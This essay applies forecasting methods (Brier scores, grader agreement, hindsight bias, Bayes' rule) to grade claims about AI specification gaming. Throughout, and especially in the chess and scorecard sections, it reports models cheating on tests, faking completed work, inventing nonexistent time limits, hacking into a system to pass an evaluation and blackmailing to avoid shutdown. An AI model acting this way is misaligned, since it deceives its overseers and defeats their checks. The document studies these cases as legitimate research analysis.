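The formula can be rearranged as (p − r)² + r(1 − r). With *r* at 0.6, the second part is 0.24, so no forecast could have an expected score below 0.24. The best forecast would be 60 per cent, so the score rewards forecasters for matching the graders' doubts. A forecast above 50 per cent beats the coin only if *r* is more than halfway from 50 per cent to the forecast. The graders must therefore be more than 60 per cent sure for a 70 per cent forecast to beat the coin, and more than 70 per cent sure for a 90 per cent forecast.

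The meaning of a forecast and its outcome can both be uncertain. If "likely" means 0.55 to 0.85 and the graders are 60 per cent sure the forecast came true, the expected score lies between 0.24 and about 0.30.

The forecaster's actual score for a 70 per cent forecast is either 0.09 or 0.49, so the grader should publish both figures beside the average. The grader should also use *r* only for doubt about the facts, not for doubt about what the forecast meant, because each reading gets its own score.

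### When to refuse a grade

Some forecasts are too vague to assign a number, because their possible scores cover too wide a range to be informative. If "possible" can mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, a forecast that an event is possible scores between 0.01 and 0.69 if the event happens and between 0.03 and 0.79 if it doesn't.

A missing deadline is another good reason to refuse to score a forecast. Without one, graders could score "agents will route around the rules trained into them" only after it came true, so its author could never be proved wrong. Graders could supply a deadline, but they would need evidence of what the author had in mind.

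In a third case, the graders are unsure whether the outcome occurred. If they put its probability between about 40 and 60 per cent, the score depends more on their uncertainty than on the forecast, so they should mark the forecast as unresolved and say what evidence would settle it.

The grader can and should make the first two kinds of refusal before looking at any results. The published results should include all refusals, with a count for each camp. Otherwise, a writer who made two clear forecasts and 20 that were too vague to score would appear to have made only two.

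### Measuring agreement between graders

Graders should work separately before they compare answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of forecasts on which two of them give the same verdict, but this can be misleading. Suppose each grader calls 80 per cent of the forecasts true. If they were choosing at random, they would both say "true" 64 per cent of the time and both say "false" 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent of the forecasts by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

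kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agreed on 76 per cent, kappa is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, which means their agreement was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

Repeating a few items also helps check whether each grader is consistent. In his quiz, Kucharski showed everyone one pair of phrases twice to see whether they would rank it the same way. Someone grading 50 forecasts could similarly see five of them again near the end.

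The share of graders who vote "yes" is a poor substitute for *r*. Ten graders who are each 60 per cent sure might all vote "yes", which would suggest certainty. Asking each grader for a probability and averaging the answers is better.

### Kurzweil and the science fiction writers

People have tried to grade loosely worded predictions before. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published many in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), including 172 about 2009. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports how volunteers graded those 172 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle.

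Nine volunteers who worked directly with Armstrong rated Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true 42 per cent of the time, and false or weakly false 46 per cent. Volunteers from a volunteering site called Youtopia were harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent. Slightly more than 10 per cent of the predictions were impossible to decide. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 as correct, or 86 per cent.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so these are hit rates, not Brier scores. For a rough comparison, suppose each prediction meant 90 per cent. Without the undecided verdicts, the first group's results would give an average Brier score of about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. Kurzweil's own count would give 0.12. The choice of grader mattered far more here than any choice between scoring rules.

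Some of the gap may come from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, then wondered why they counted as two predictions. Kurzweil gets one out of two right if the halves are scored separately, and zero out of one if they are scored together.

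Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. The 34 volunteers gave 3,078 verdicts, about half of which were flatly "false". He measured their disagreement by the standard deviation of the verdicts on each prediction. On a scale from 1 to 5, this would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly and 2 if half the volunteers chose each extreme. The average was 0.97, so agreement was moderate. One of the most divisive predictions was that students not having a computer would "rarely" be an issue, probably because of the word "rarely". The volunteers were unanimous about five predictions and judged all five false.

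Armstrong had told the raters to ignore how obvious a prediction was. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue, which may have been easy to foresee.

In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for difficulty as well as accuracy. Its researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. They marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time.

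Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. That wouldn't work for the forecasts about specification gaming, because none of them has a date to average.

Readers soon challenged some of the verdicts. In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this incorrect, taking it to mean space travel for the masses. One reader objected that people had been in space long before 1999. The reader then found the original passage, about old people retiring to the Moon, and admitted it favoured Arb's interpretation. A careful grader who saw only the quoted sentence would have reached the wrong verdict.

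Even clearly worded forecasts take some judgement to score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes predictions with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and its authors grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for partly right predictions. Half credit makes a much larger difference for the ten predictions made in 2025. Two were hits and five were partly right, so the rate is 20 per cent without half credit and 45 per cent with it. Scorers should therefore decide in advance whether to give half credit.

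### Language models as graders

Human grading is slow, which is a reason to give the work to a language model. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro each searched the web and gave a verdict. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion.

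An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the agents had made four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8. Two of the errors were wrong answers, and the other two were questions the agents should have thrown out because the required data were unavailable.

Five per cent is probably too optimistic for old, vague forecasts. The 1,499 questions were filtered from more than 14,000 and had passed a strict test for ambiguity. Even so, the expert thought 3 of the 100 were unanswerable, and the historical rate on Metaculus, where people write the questions, is about 8 per cent. The Gemini agents alone wouldn't have thrown out any of the 1,499, so they are poorly suited to judging vague forecasts, which often have no answer.

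The agents also had trouble confirming that an event hadn't happened if it would have received little publicity. An optimist's forecast that AI agents will rarely game ordinary tasks raises the same problem. If a model searches for reports of gaming and finds few, the forecast may be right, or nobody may have checked for gaming.

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it might seem. Two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently instructed copy on 100 or more. A group of graders should therefore include different models and at least one person.

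*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models gave probability words much the same numbers as people do, but gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. A model with information about the outcome may therefore read "likely" as 85 per cent in a forecast that came true and 55 per cent in one that failed. This can make a poor forecaster look skilful, as described above. The remedy is to ask the model about the phrase on its own, before it is given the forecast.

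### Why a few related forecasts cannot show skill

We can't learn much about a forecaster's skill from a handful of results, even if we grade them perfectly. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70 per cent every time and another says 60. The better forecaster gets the better Brier score only if at least seven of the events happen, and the chance of that is about 65 per cent. With 100 events, the better forecaster's chance of getting the better score rises to about 84 per cent. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament organisers to start with thousands of people and on the order of 100 questions if they want to find skilled forecasters.

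A coin flip can be too low a standard. Only 29 per cent of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' set resolved as "yes", so someone who knew this and answered 29 per cent every time would have scored about 0.21. For an old forecast about AI, a better comparison is the score an informed reader of the time would have got.

The calculation above assumes that the events are unrelated. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that anyone could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

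Surveys of AI researchers show how much difference this can make. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares a 2016 survey with a 2022 repeat, both of which asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. By his grading, the 2016 group had been too early on six and too late on six, which looks excellent. The 2022 group, mostly new people from the same field, was too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he wrote. But ChatGPT, which came out three months after the second survey, accounted for five of the nine, so a single product had a large part in making the second group look so much worse.

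Barnett's three forecasts in the record have a similar weakness. They all depend largely on whether the training methods of 2023 would keep producing well-behaved models, so they should count as closer to one forecast than three.

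## Judging explanations offered after the evidence is in

A forecaster who scores badly usually has an explanation, and sometimes the explanation is right. Tetlock asked political experts for conditional forecasts ("if this happens, that will follow") and went back to them once events had confirmed or contradicted the forecasts. His 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines the "belief-system defenses" of the experts who were wrong, and whether those defences were rational.

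Several of the defences in Tetlock's catalogue are common in arguments about AI:

- Right but early: the country hasn't broken up yet, but give it ten years.
- It almost happened: Soviet hardliners lost power, but the coup of August 1991 could easily have succeeded.
- The conditions were not met: radical reform would have rescued the economy, but the government never really tried it.

Any of these excuses may be true. Someone who expected a war and saw one narrowly averted did know something. But experts have little reason to look for the same excuses when they are right, and hardly anyone volunteers that a successful forecast almost failed. Tetlock found that experts who strongly preferred simple theories and firm conclusions were especially prone to overconfidence and to keeping their beliefs despite contrary evidence.

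### Remembering a forecast that nobody wrote down

An explanation is harder to check if its author misremembers the forecast. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities than they had to events that happened.

Psychologists call this kind of error hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a roughly 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some also read a sentence giving the event's outcome. For most of these students, the stated outcome was false.

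Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Those told, wrongly, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among students not told the outcome. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by 10.8 points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

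In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but they still overestimated what they would have known. Students also overestimated what other people had known, so a grader who tries to work out what an informed reader in 2017 would have predicted may make the same mistake.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications of the paper, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect in 890 people, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the original finding. A grader therefore shouldn't subtract 10.8 percentage points from every remembered forecast, though an error of that size would matter. If someone would have said 50 per cent in advance and later remembers saying 61, the Brier score for an event that happened improves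 from 0.25 to about 0.15.

A later LessWrong discussion contains a candid example of the problem. One participant wrote that anyone could have predicted three years earlier that RLHF would seem to work for a long time, so its success was already "priced in". When somebody asked whether they had given RLHF no chance of failing by then, the participant said they had given it some chance, but hadn't written down any guesses and found it difficult to say how much. They also found it hard not to feel that they had held the surviving view "all along". They may well have held it, but being right would feel much the same as hindsight bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger that the past will seem free of surprises while the future is full of them.

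### What each camp says

Pessimists usually explain well-behaved chatbots in one of two ways. Some say they expected AI to behave well until it became powerful, and others say their theory only ever concerned superintelligence. The first explanation includes a forecast of good behaviour, which can turn out to be wrong. The LessWrong commenter who expected AI to "look pretty great until it explodes" should therefore lose a little credit for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't change the score of someone whose theory covers only superintelligence.

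When a model cheats, optimists tend to reply that the test was unfair, that the instructions were ambiguous or that developers will fix it. Complaints about tests and instructions are versions of Tetlock's unmet-conditions defense. With "developers will fix it", optimists claim that they will be proved right later, as pessimists do with "wait until it's powerful".

### The 2023 exchange

In the 2023 LessWrong thread, a commenter who appears to be Turner criticized the "until it explodes" view, arguing that a theory is weaker if it fits every possible course of events before the disaster. If one theory spreads its probability over many outcomes and another concentrates it on the outcome that occurs, the second should gain credibility at the first's expense.

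His opponent answered that both theories probably predicted the same things in the short term, so both earned the same credit. Evidence that could distinguish them would come later, perhaps too late to help anyone. The opponent hadn't thought disaster was likely by 2023, so surviving until then proved little, but agreed that still being alive in 20 or 30 years would count in favor of Turner's side.

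Turner denied that the short-term predictions were the same. He argued that if specifying complicated human goals is laborious and fragile, we should have expected it to be very hard to get GPT-4 to help people. A helpful GPT-4 has to count against the pessimists' theory, because everyone would have treated an unhelpful one as support for it.

Turner also argued that people who thought it would be very hard for an AI to reason about its own future outputs should have been surprised by Constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks possible training examples against written principles such as "Be nice". He admitted that this was a crude form of such reasoning, so a pessimist could say it isn't the kind they meant.

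Turner's best example was a disagreement from before the result was known. He had told his opponent in person that he expected his method of steering language models to work. By his account, the opponent expected it to fail, and it worked. Nobody had to work out afterward what either theory implied. But the result concerned steering, so it provides little evidence about whether models will game their tasks.

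Another participant thought the whole comparison was a mistake, because a good theory of Go is no worse for being useless in chess. The pessimists' arguments were about the world after AI matches people in general ability, so this participant thought critics should examine the arguments themselves rather than events before that point. The participant also accepted that if the pessimists' theory had predicted present-day AI well, that shouldn't count in its favour either.

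### How far the evidence moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under theory A / probability under theory B)

Suppose an optimist's theory gave GPT-4 a 0.8 probability of behaving well, and a pessimist's theory gave it 0.4. GPT-4's good behaviour then doubles the odds in favour of the optimist's theory. If we thought the two theories equally likely beforehand, the probability of the pessimist's theory falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The table shows the results for other values of the pessimist's figure, with the optimist's held at 0.8.

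| Probability the pessimist's theory gave to good behaviour | Chance that the pessimist's theory is right if GPT-4 behaves well | The same chance if it behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

A theory that allows anything belongs in the row for 0.5. It does only somewhat worse than a rival that gave 0.8 to what happened, and it would have done much better than that rival if GPT-4 had behaved badly. Vagueness hurts a theory more when there are many possible outcomes. A theory that spreads its probability evenly over ten outcomes gives each only 0.1, so a rival that gave 0.8 to the correct outcome beats it by eight to one.

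Turner's remark about a hopeless GPT-4 also follows from the rule. We started with a 50% probability for pessimism. The pessimist gave good behaviour a probability of 40% and the optimist gave it 80%, so its overall probability was 60%. Good behaviour would lower the probability of pessimism to 33%, and bad behaviour would raise it to 75%. The average, weighted by how likely each result was, is 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 75% = 50%, the same as at the start. So if bad behaviour would make a theory more probable, good behaviour must make it less probable.

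If the opponent was right that both theories predicted the same near term, the bottom row applies and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. The dispute is then about which row describes the pessimists' theory, which arithmetic can't settle. Forecasters are unlikely to provide the needed probabilities unless asked. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts rarely considered how probable an event would be if their own view of the world was wrong. A grader should ask each side, preferably before the event, how probable it is if their view is right and how probable it is if their view is wrong.

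The rule also shows why survival was weak evidence in 2023. If a pessimist had given 5 per cent to a disaster by then and an optimist had given it none, survival would shift the odds towards the optimist by a factor of only about 1.05. If the pessimist gives 80 per cent to a disaster by 2050 and the optimist gives 5 per cent, survival until then would shift the odds by a factor of almost five.

In the later LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that models had applied their training to new situations better than many people feared in 2022, and put the shift in the odds at about one bit, or a factor of two. Small shifts like this can add up. Five unrelated successes, each with a probability of 0.8 under one theory and 0.5 under the other, would move the odds by a factor of more than ten. Successes from five chatbots trained in similar ways would move them less, because those successes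 are related.

### Evidence that counts only when it helps

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take Turner's objection further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a theory about today's training methods is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, which critics accuse of endangering the world.

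One commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, and that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. This is a reasonable defence of the arguments, but it is no reason to credit them as forecasts.

Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss current models. According to Barnett and colleagues, the book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and presents them as what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares also call an AI's friendly statements weak evidence about its motives, because developers repeatedly trained it to make them.

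It is reasonable to treat friendliness and cheating differently as evidence. If training would make a model sound friendly whatever its motives, its friendliness is almost certain under both the optimistic and the pessimistic theory, so seeing it barely changes the odds between them. Cheating that developers tried to prevent is more informative. But a pessimist who reasons this way can no longer say that today's models are outside the theory's scope, and should name some behaviour in them that would count against it.

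Barnett and colleagues answer that all six kinds of misbehaviour are recognisably human, so the list better supports a theory of "human drives". This theory has much the same weakness, because people cheat, flatter and blackmail, and it is hard to think of a misdeed by a language model that has no human precedent. The models do behave strangely when users give them jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat their training. Barnett and colleagues set this evidence aside because they see no reason to expect superintelligent systems to face such inputs. They may be right, but excluding this evidence also limits what can count against their theory.

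### Cheating at chess

Optimists have a stronger complaint about a chess experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. The researchers gave models access to a computer and told them to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. They also told the models to look around before starting. Some models then edited the file that stored the position so that they were winning.

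OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 did this without anyone suggesting it, and o3 did it more often. GPT-4o, o1, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet never did it when given the same instructions.

A critic on LessWrong argued that the experiment didn't show cheating. Editing a game file is cheating in a tournament, but not when a programmer wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position. According to the critic, the models were free to use the files, broke through no security and had no reason to think they were in a contest. They also couldn't expect to beat Stockfish honestly, so any model that won would look like a cheat. If you could leave a locked room only by defeating a chess program, few people would blame you for changing the position.

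The critic also compared the models to landscapers. Suppose you wave towards some fallen branches and ask the landscapers to clear up the mess. You have reason to worry about them if they also demolish a gazebo, but if they throw away your unlabelled sculpture made of branches, you gave them bad instructions. Researchers can write any number of bad instructions, and they will learn very little about the model from the resulting failures.

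Defenders of the experiment replied that chess has well-known rules and that the models knew them. o3 kept cheating even when the researchers removed the line about looking around. One defender pointed out that nobody had demanded such a charitable reading of OpenAI's boat, which nobody thought was malicious. Another predicted that if you described the set-up to ten random people without using the word "cheating", more than half would say the model had cheated.

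The differences between models are the strongest part of the reply. If ambiguous instructions were the whole explanation, we would expect models with the same instructions to behave more alike. The critic could answer that o3 understood its odd situation better than weaker models did. That explanation implies that newer and more capable models should edit the file at least as often, including those that rarely cheat elsewhere. One defender expected them to do it much less often, and it would be worth testing which prediction is right.

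It is still hard to judge the models' behavior by the designers' intentions, because they built the game, which they called a "misalignment honeypot", partly to see whether models would do this. A fairer standard might be what a careful human assistant would have done with the same message. That assistant would probably have told the user how the game was won.

### Did reinforcement learning change the question?

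Mowshowitz (2025), in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, discusses an explanation that could be used to defend both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. The writer Benjamin Todd had written that language models "were aligned by default", while agents trained with reinforcement learning "reward hack by default". Mowshowitz largely agreed. On this account, RLHF made chat models behave approximately well as part of making them useful. Reasoning models went through far more reinforcement learning, and they often use their new abilities to exploit the measures of their success.

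Others in the discussion doubted that the division was so clear. RLHF is itself a form of reinforcement learning, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, misbehaved in 2023 though it was not a reasoning model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that language models had needed a lot of work before they behaved well, so agents might improve in the same way.

Some of o3's false statements don't look like attempts to game anything. It told one user that it had spent a weekend reading some documents, a claim that nobody would believe and that gained it nothing. The user thought o3 was improvising what a person might say after the same task. A grader who counts every false statement from a reasoning model as reward hacking will give pessimists too much credit.

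Patel also asked whether companies would have to solve reward hacking to make agents useful. They have a commercial reason to try, because a coding agent that fakes its test results isn't much use. Mowshowitz worried that if developers punish the hacks they can detect, models will learn to use ones they can't. The measured cheating rate would then probably fall whether developers had fixed the problem or only hidden it. To tell the difference, a grader needs checks that developers didn't use in training.

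One reader asked whether anyone had predicted that major companies would release models that misbehaved so blatantly. The reader couldn't recall an explicit forecast, and two AI models didn't produce one either. The closest anyone found was in Christiano's 2023 talk, which forecast failures outside the laboratory.

### Three tests for a late explanation

A grader can ask whether the forecaster stated the qualification before the evidence came in, whether it rules out any possible result, and whether the forecaster would accept a similar qualification from someone who had made the opposite forecast.

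Some pessimists had already stated the limit on scope, including in Arbital's 2016 page on edge instantiation. In 2017 Christiano warned that it is easy to be too optimistic about exactly when a method that doesn't scale will break down. Pessimists who stated no such limit can't use Arbital's or Christiano's to defend their own forecasts.

By the same test, Barnett has an excuse for one forecast but not another. He claimed that the method behind the assistants of 2023 would scale, so he can fairly say that heavier reinforcement learning is a different method. His forecast that near-future AIs wouldn't fail dramatically mentioned no method, so the excuse doesn't cover it. Optimists who expected AI to pick up the unstated parts of a request, as a competent employee does, can blame a failure on ambiguity only where a competent employee would have been unsure too.

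"Wait until it's powerful" doesn't rule anything out until someone says how powerful, and "Developers will fix it" needs a date for the same reason. The claim that ambiguous instructions cause the cheating is easier to test, because it implies that clear instructions should stop it. Strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of programming puzzles, but requests not to cheat made little difference in METR's tests. Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation for only some of the results.

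A reader can test whether an author would accept an explanation from the other side by imagining the opposite result. An optimist who dismisses the chess experiment because researchers designed it to tempt the models should also dismiss a demonstration of good behaviour that a company designed to reassure its customers. A pessimist who thinks friendly chatbots are no evidence about superintelligence should say the same about cheating agents. The participant with the Go analogy accepted this, which makes that version of the scope argument more believable than most.

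An explanation that passes all three tests should change the grade, often to "unresolved" because the conditions for the forecast haven't arisen yet. If an explanation fails, the original grade stands, but the explanation may still be useful as a new forecast, dated from when it was offered. Todd's claim that agents trained with reinforcement learning cheat by default gets no credit for o3, which was already cheating, but it can gain or lose credit based on the agents that companies released afterwards.

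## A worked scorecard for both camps

Seven recorded claims cover most of the argument about specification gaming. Three come from pessimists, three from optimists and one from a LessWrong commenter who fits neither camp. Each claim gets two grades as of December 2026, one for a strict reading and one for a charitable reading. "Held" means the claim fits what has happened, "failed" means it doesn't, and "mixed" means there is good evidence on both sides. "Cannot be graded" means the conditions the claim describes haven't arisen. Five of the claims had no deadline, so for them "failed" can only mean "not true by the end of 2026".

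The grades also draw on four accounts by people who work on AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's models behaved in his own projects. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a more hopeful account in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) collects cases from early reasoning models. Lauro Langosco's 2023 reply to Barnett explains what would persuade him that human values are easy to specify.

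| Claim | Strict reading | Charitable reading | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches fail and systems find the next loophole (Arbital, 2016) | Mixed: most simple fixes fail on today's best agents | Held: an agent barred from one trick often finds a similar one | OpenAI fixed an internal system its models were misusing, and within days they found another way to misuse it | Simple changes to training cut one kind of misbehaviour to "essentially 0", according to Leike |
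| The cauldron is "pretty realistic" (Soares, 2017) | Failed: a general AI takes everyday requests too literally and does serious damage | Cannot be graded: a smarter-than-human system goes to extremes for a simple goal | Agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test | Chatbots handle everyday requests sensibly |
| It is hard to specify what people want (MIRI, 2007–2017) | Failed: it is hard to get a usable statement of ordinary people's judgements | Cannot be graded: it is hard to state goals that stay good when a very powerful system pursues them | Models trained too hard against a learned reward produce gibberish, as Langosco points out | GPT-4 judges outcomes nearly as well as an average person |
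| Edge instantiation "isn't a big problem" (Turner, 2023) | Mixed: it is too rare for ordinary users to notice | Mixed: developers can fix it without much trouble | Transluce found severe cases of two bad behaviours in only about 2% of real coding sessions each | Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to |
| Near-future AIs won't "fail dramatically" on tasks like the cauldron (Barnett, 2023) | Failed: no AI fails dramatically on any limited task | Held: AI assistants don't wreck things by misreading simple requests | Chatbots handle everyday requests sensibly | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
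| Models trained with RLHF do what people intend, not what they literally say (Barnett, 2023) | Mixed: this is true of all their work, including long tasks | Held: this is true of most ordinary requests | RLHF removed misbehaviour from casual chats in Anthropic's research | On some very hard tasks, Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time |
| Failure will come with agency and won't look like stupid literalism (LessWrong commenter, 2023) | Mixed: RLHF stops working in highly agentic systems | Held: the worst failures come from agents that know what people meant | Reasoning models work out how they are being evaluated and cheat on purpose | Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's audits than less capable models |

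Turner's two readings are the ones that were still uncertain when he wrote.

### Three claims that fail on only one reading

The claim that specification is difficult, Soares's cauldron example and Barnett's forecast about similar tasks all fail when read strictly but not when read charitably. Soares and Barnett were discussing the same enchanted broom, and the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence for Soares and against Barnett. The agents had the limited goal of doing well in a test and went to extraordinary lengths to achieve it, which is uncomfortably similar to flooding a room to fill a cauldron.

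The strict reading of Soares still fails despite the similarity. It says that a general AI will do serious damage when people give it everyday jobs, but the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, in which breaking into systems is part of the work. By then people had also given chatbots an enormous number of everyday jobs with very few disasters. The charitable reading is about systems smarter than people. Anyone who thinks the agents of 2026 are already that smart would change "cannot be graded" to "mixed", because the break-in would count for Soares and the many uneventful runs would count against him.

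Barnett's grade depends on what counts as similar to the cauldron. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he extended his forecast to "any other functionally similar tasks". Filling a cauldron and passing a test are both limited jobs that a system can overdo, so on a strict reading the break-in refutes his forecast. But just before this he praised GPT-4 for doing what he intended and not what he literally asked, so a reader in 2023 would probably have taken the forecast to be about misunderstood requests. OpenAI's agents acted against their instructions, and nothing suggests they misunderstood those instructions.

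July 2026, 33 months after Barnett's post, should still count as the "near future" for him, since he was asking Soares at the time for predictions about 2028.

On specification, Barnett was confident enough in the strict reading to say he would be interested in betting against anyone who thought AI systems would not soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He argued that it was unfair to demand more than human reliability. He pointed out that the 2007 essay is about the judgements "you would make", which suggests an ordinary person's judgements. He also cited a later essay in which Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for "total alignment of superintelligences on exact human values".

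Langosco defended the charitable reading. He argued that people could always have tried to specify human values by pointing at a person. Pointing at a language model now works almost as well, but he didn't think this made specification any easier. In his view, the hard part is getting a system to pursue those values rather than some error in the pointer. He also noted that the 2007 essay lists three kinds of genie, including one that is safe only because it isn't very powerful or intelligent, and put GPT-4 in that group.

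Suppose it turned out to be easy to write a simple function that scores every action an AI could take, so that always choosing the highest-scoring action led to good outcomes for people. Langosco said he would then accept that specification was easier than he had thought. But he also said that language models rescuing mothers from burning buildings within five years would not show that anyone had solved the problem. His version of the claim could therefore be shown to be wrong, but not by the behaviour of 2026 models.

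### The working for the other four

Greenblatt's account of trying to get Claude Opus 4.5 to finish its work closely resembles Arbital's cycle of patches and loopholes. The model tended to stop partway through large tasks and report that they were complete. He told it to resist its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored him. He added a checklist to complete before finishing, but it would fix some problems and skip through the remaining steps. He had it call in another AI as a reviewer, but when the reviewer found missing work, the model cited time limits that didn't exist. He then prevented it from finishing until it printed a statement that it had completed the checklist, and it sometimes printed the statement falsely.

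This is good evidence for the charitable reading. But the story doesn't show that patches are hopeless, because Greenblatt's final arrangement mostly solved the problem. It did make the work slower and the results bloated.

Leike reports a case in which simple fixes worked much better. Most of the early reasoning models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic added examples of good behaviour and some new exercises to its training, and starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the rate of this kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0", where it remained when Leike wrote in January 2026. This success is only indirect evidence about patches, because blackmail in a staged scenario is different from looking for loopholes in a task. The strict grade is "mixed" because nobody has counted how many simple fixes held and how many failed.

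The two readings of Turner's remark get the same grade for different reasons. People who use chatbots for everyday questions may never notice an extreme solution, but programmers noticed quickly. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained in 2025 that it regularly gamed their tasks. Developers have since fixed some of this, but Mythos Preview's 20 per cent cheating rate was similar to the rates of earlier Anthropic models, and Greenblatt thinks the company was probably trying to lower it. A grader who considers hard-coding the answers to a test too ordinary to be "edge instantiation" would give Turner a better grade on both readings.

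Barnett's claim about intentions does well on ordinary requests and badly on the hardest work. He wrote that GPT-4's ability to do what people meant would become "increasingly apparent" as models improved. For a while the opposite happened. In Palisade's chess experiment, o1-preview sometimes edited the game file without any hint that it should, while the older GPT-4o didn't when given the same instructions. According to Leike's figures, the trend then reversed in the second half of 2025.

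The LessWrong commenter's best evidence is how the cheating changed. OpenAI's boat found its lagoon by trial and error, but later models reason about the test. Two of them cheated on METR's tests, and neither did so by taking its instructions too literally. METR asked o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model without changing what the program does. After several failed attempts, o1-preview replaced the training with a copy of an existing model plus some random noise, to "simulate" the result. In another test, o3 copied the reference answer and called this a "cheating route" in its own code.

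The strict reading requires RLHF to stop working in such systems, and that hasn't clearly happened. METR tested o3 before its release and found attempts at cheating in only 1 to 2 per cent of runs across two sets of tasks. Some later models were more capable than o3 and better behaved. The commenter might have had in mind systems much more agentic than any of these, in which case even a score of "mixed" is premature.

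### Swapping the standards

The table uses somewhat different standards for the two camps. For example, a single incident was enough to fail Barnett's forecast, while Soares's failed because of how AI systems usually behave. To check whether this is fair, we can apply each standard to the other camp.

| Standard | Where the table uses it | What happens to the other camp |
|---|---|---|
| One dramatic incident is enough | To fail Barnett on the cauldron | Soares's strict grade rises from failed to mixed |
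| Usual behaviour decides | To fail Soares on the cauldron | Barnett's strict grade on the same subject rises from failed to held |
| Authors can limit a claim to one kind of system | To excuse Soares and MIRI until smarter-than-human systems exist | Barnett's strict grade on intentions rises from mixed to held |
| Today's agents count as evidence | To grade all the optimists | The charitable grades for the cauldron and specification change from "cannot be graded" to mixed |
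| Very hard, unusual work counts | To support the claim that patches fail | Barnett's charitable grade on intentions falls from held to mixed |
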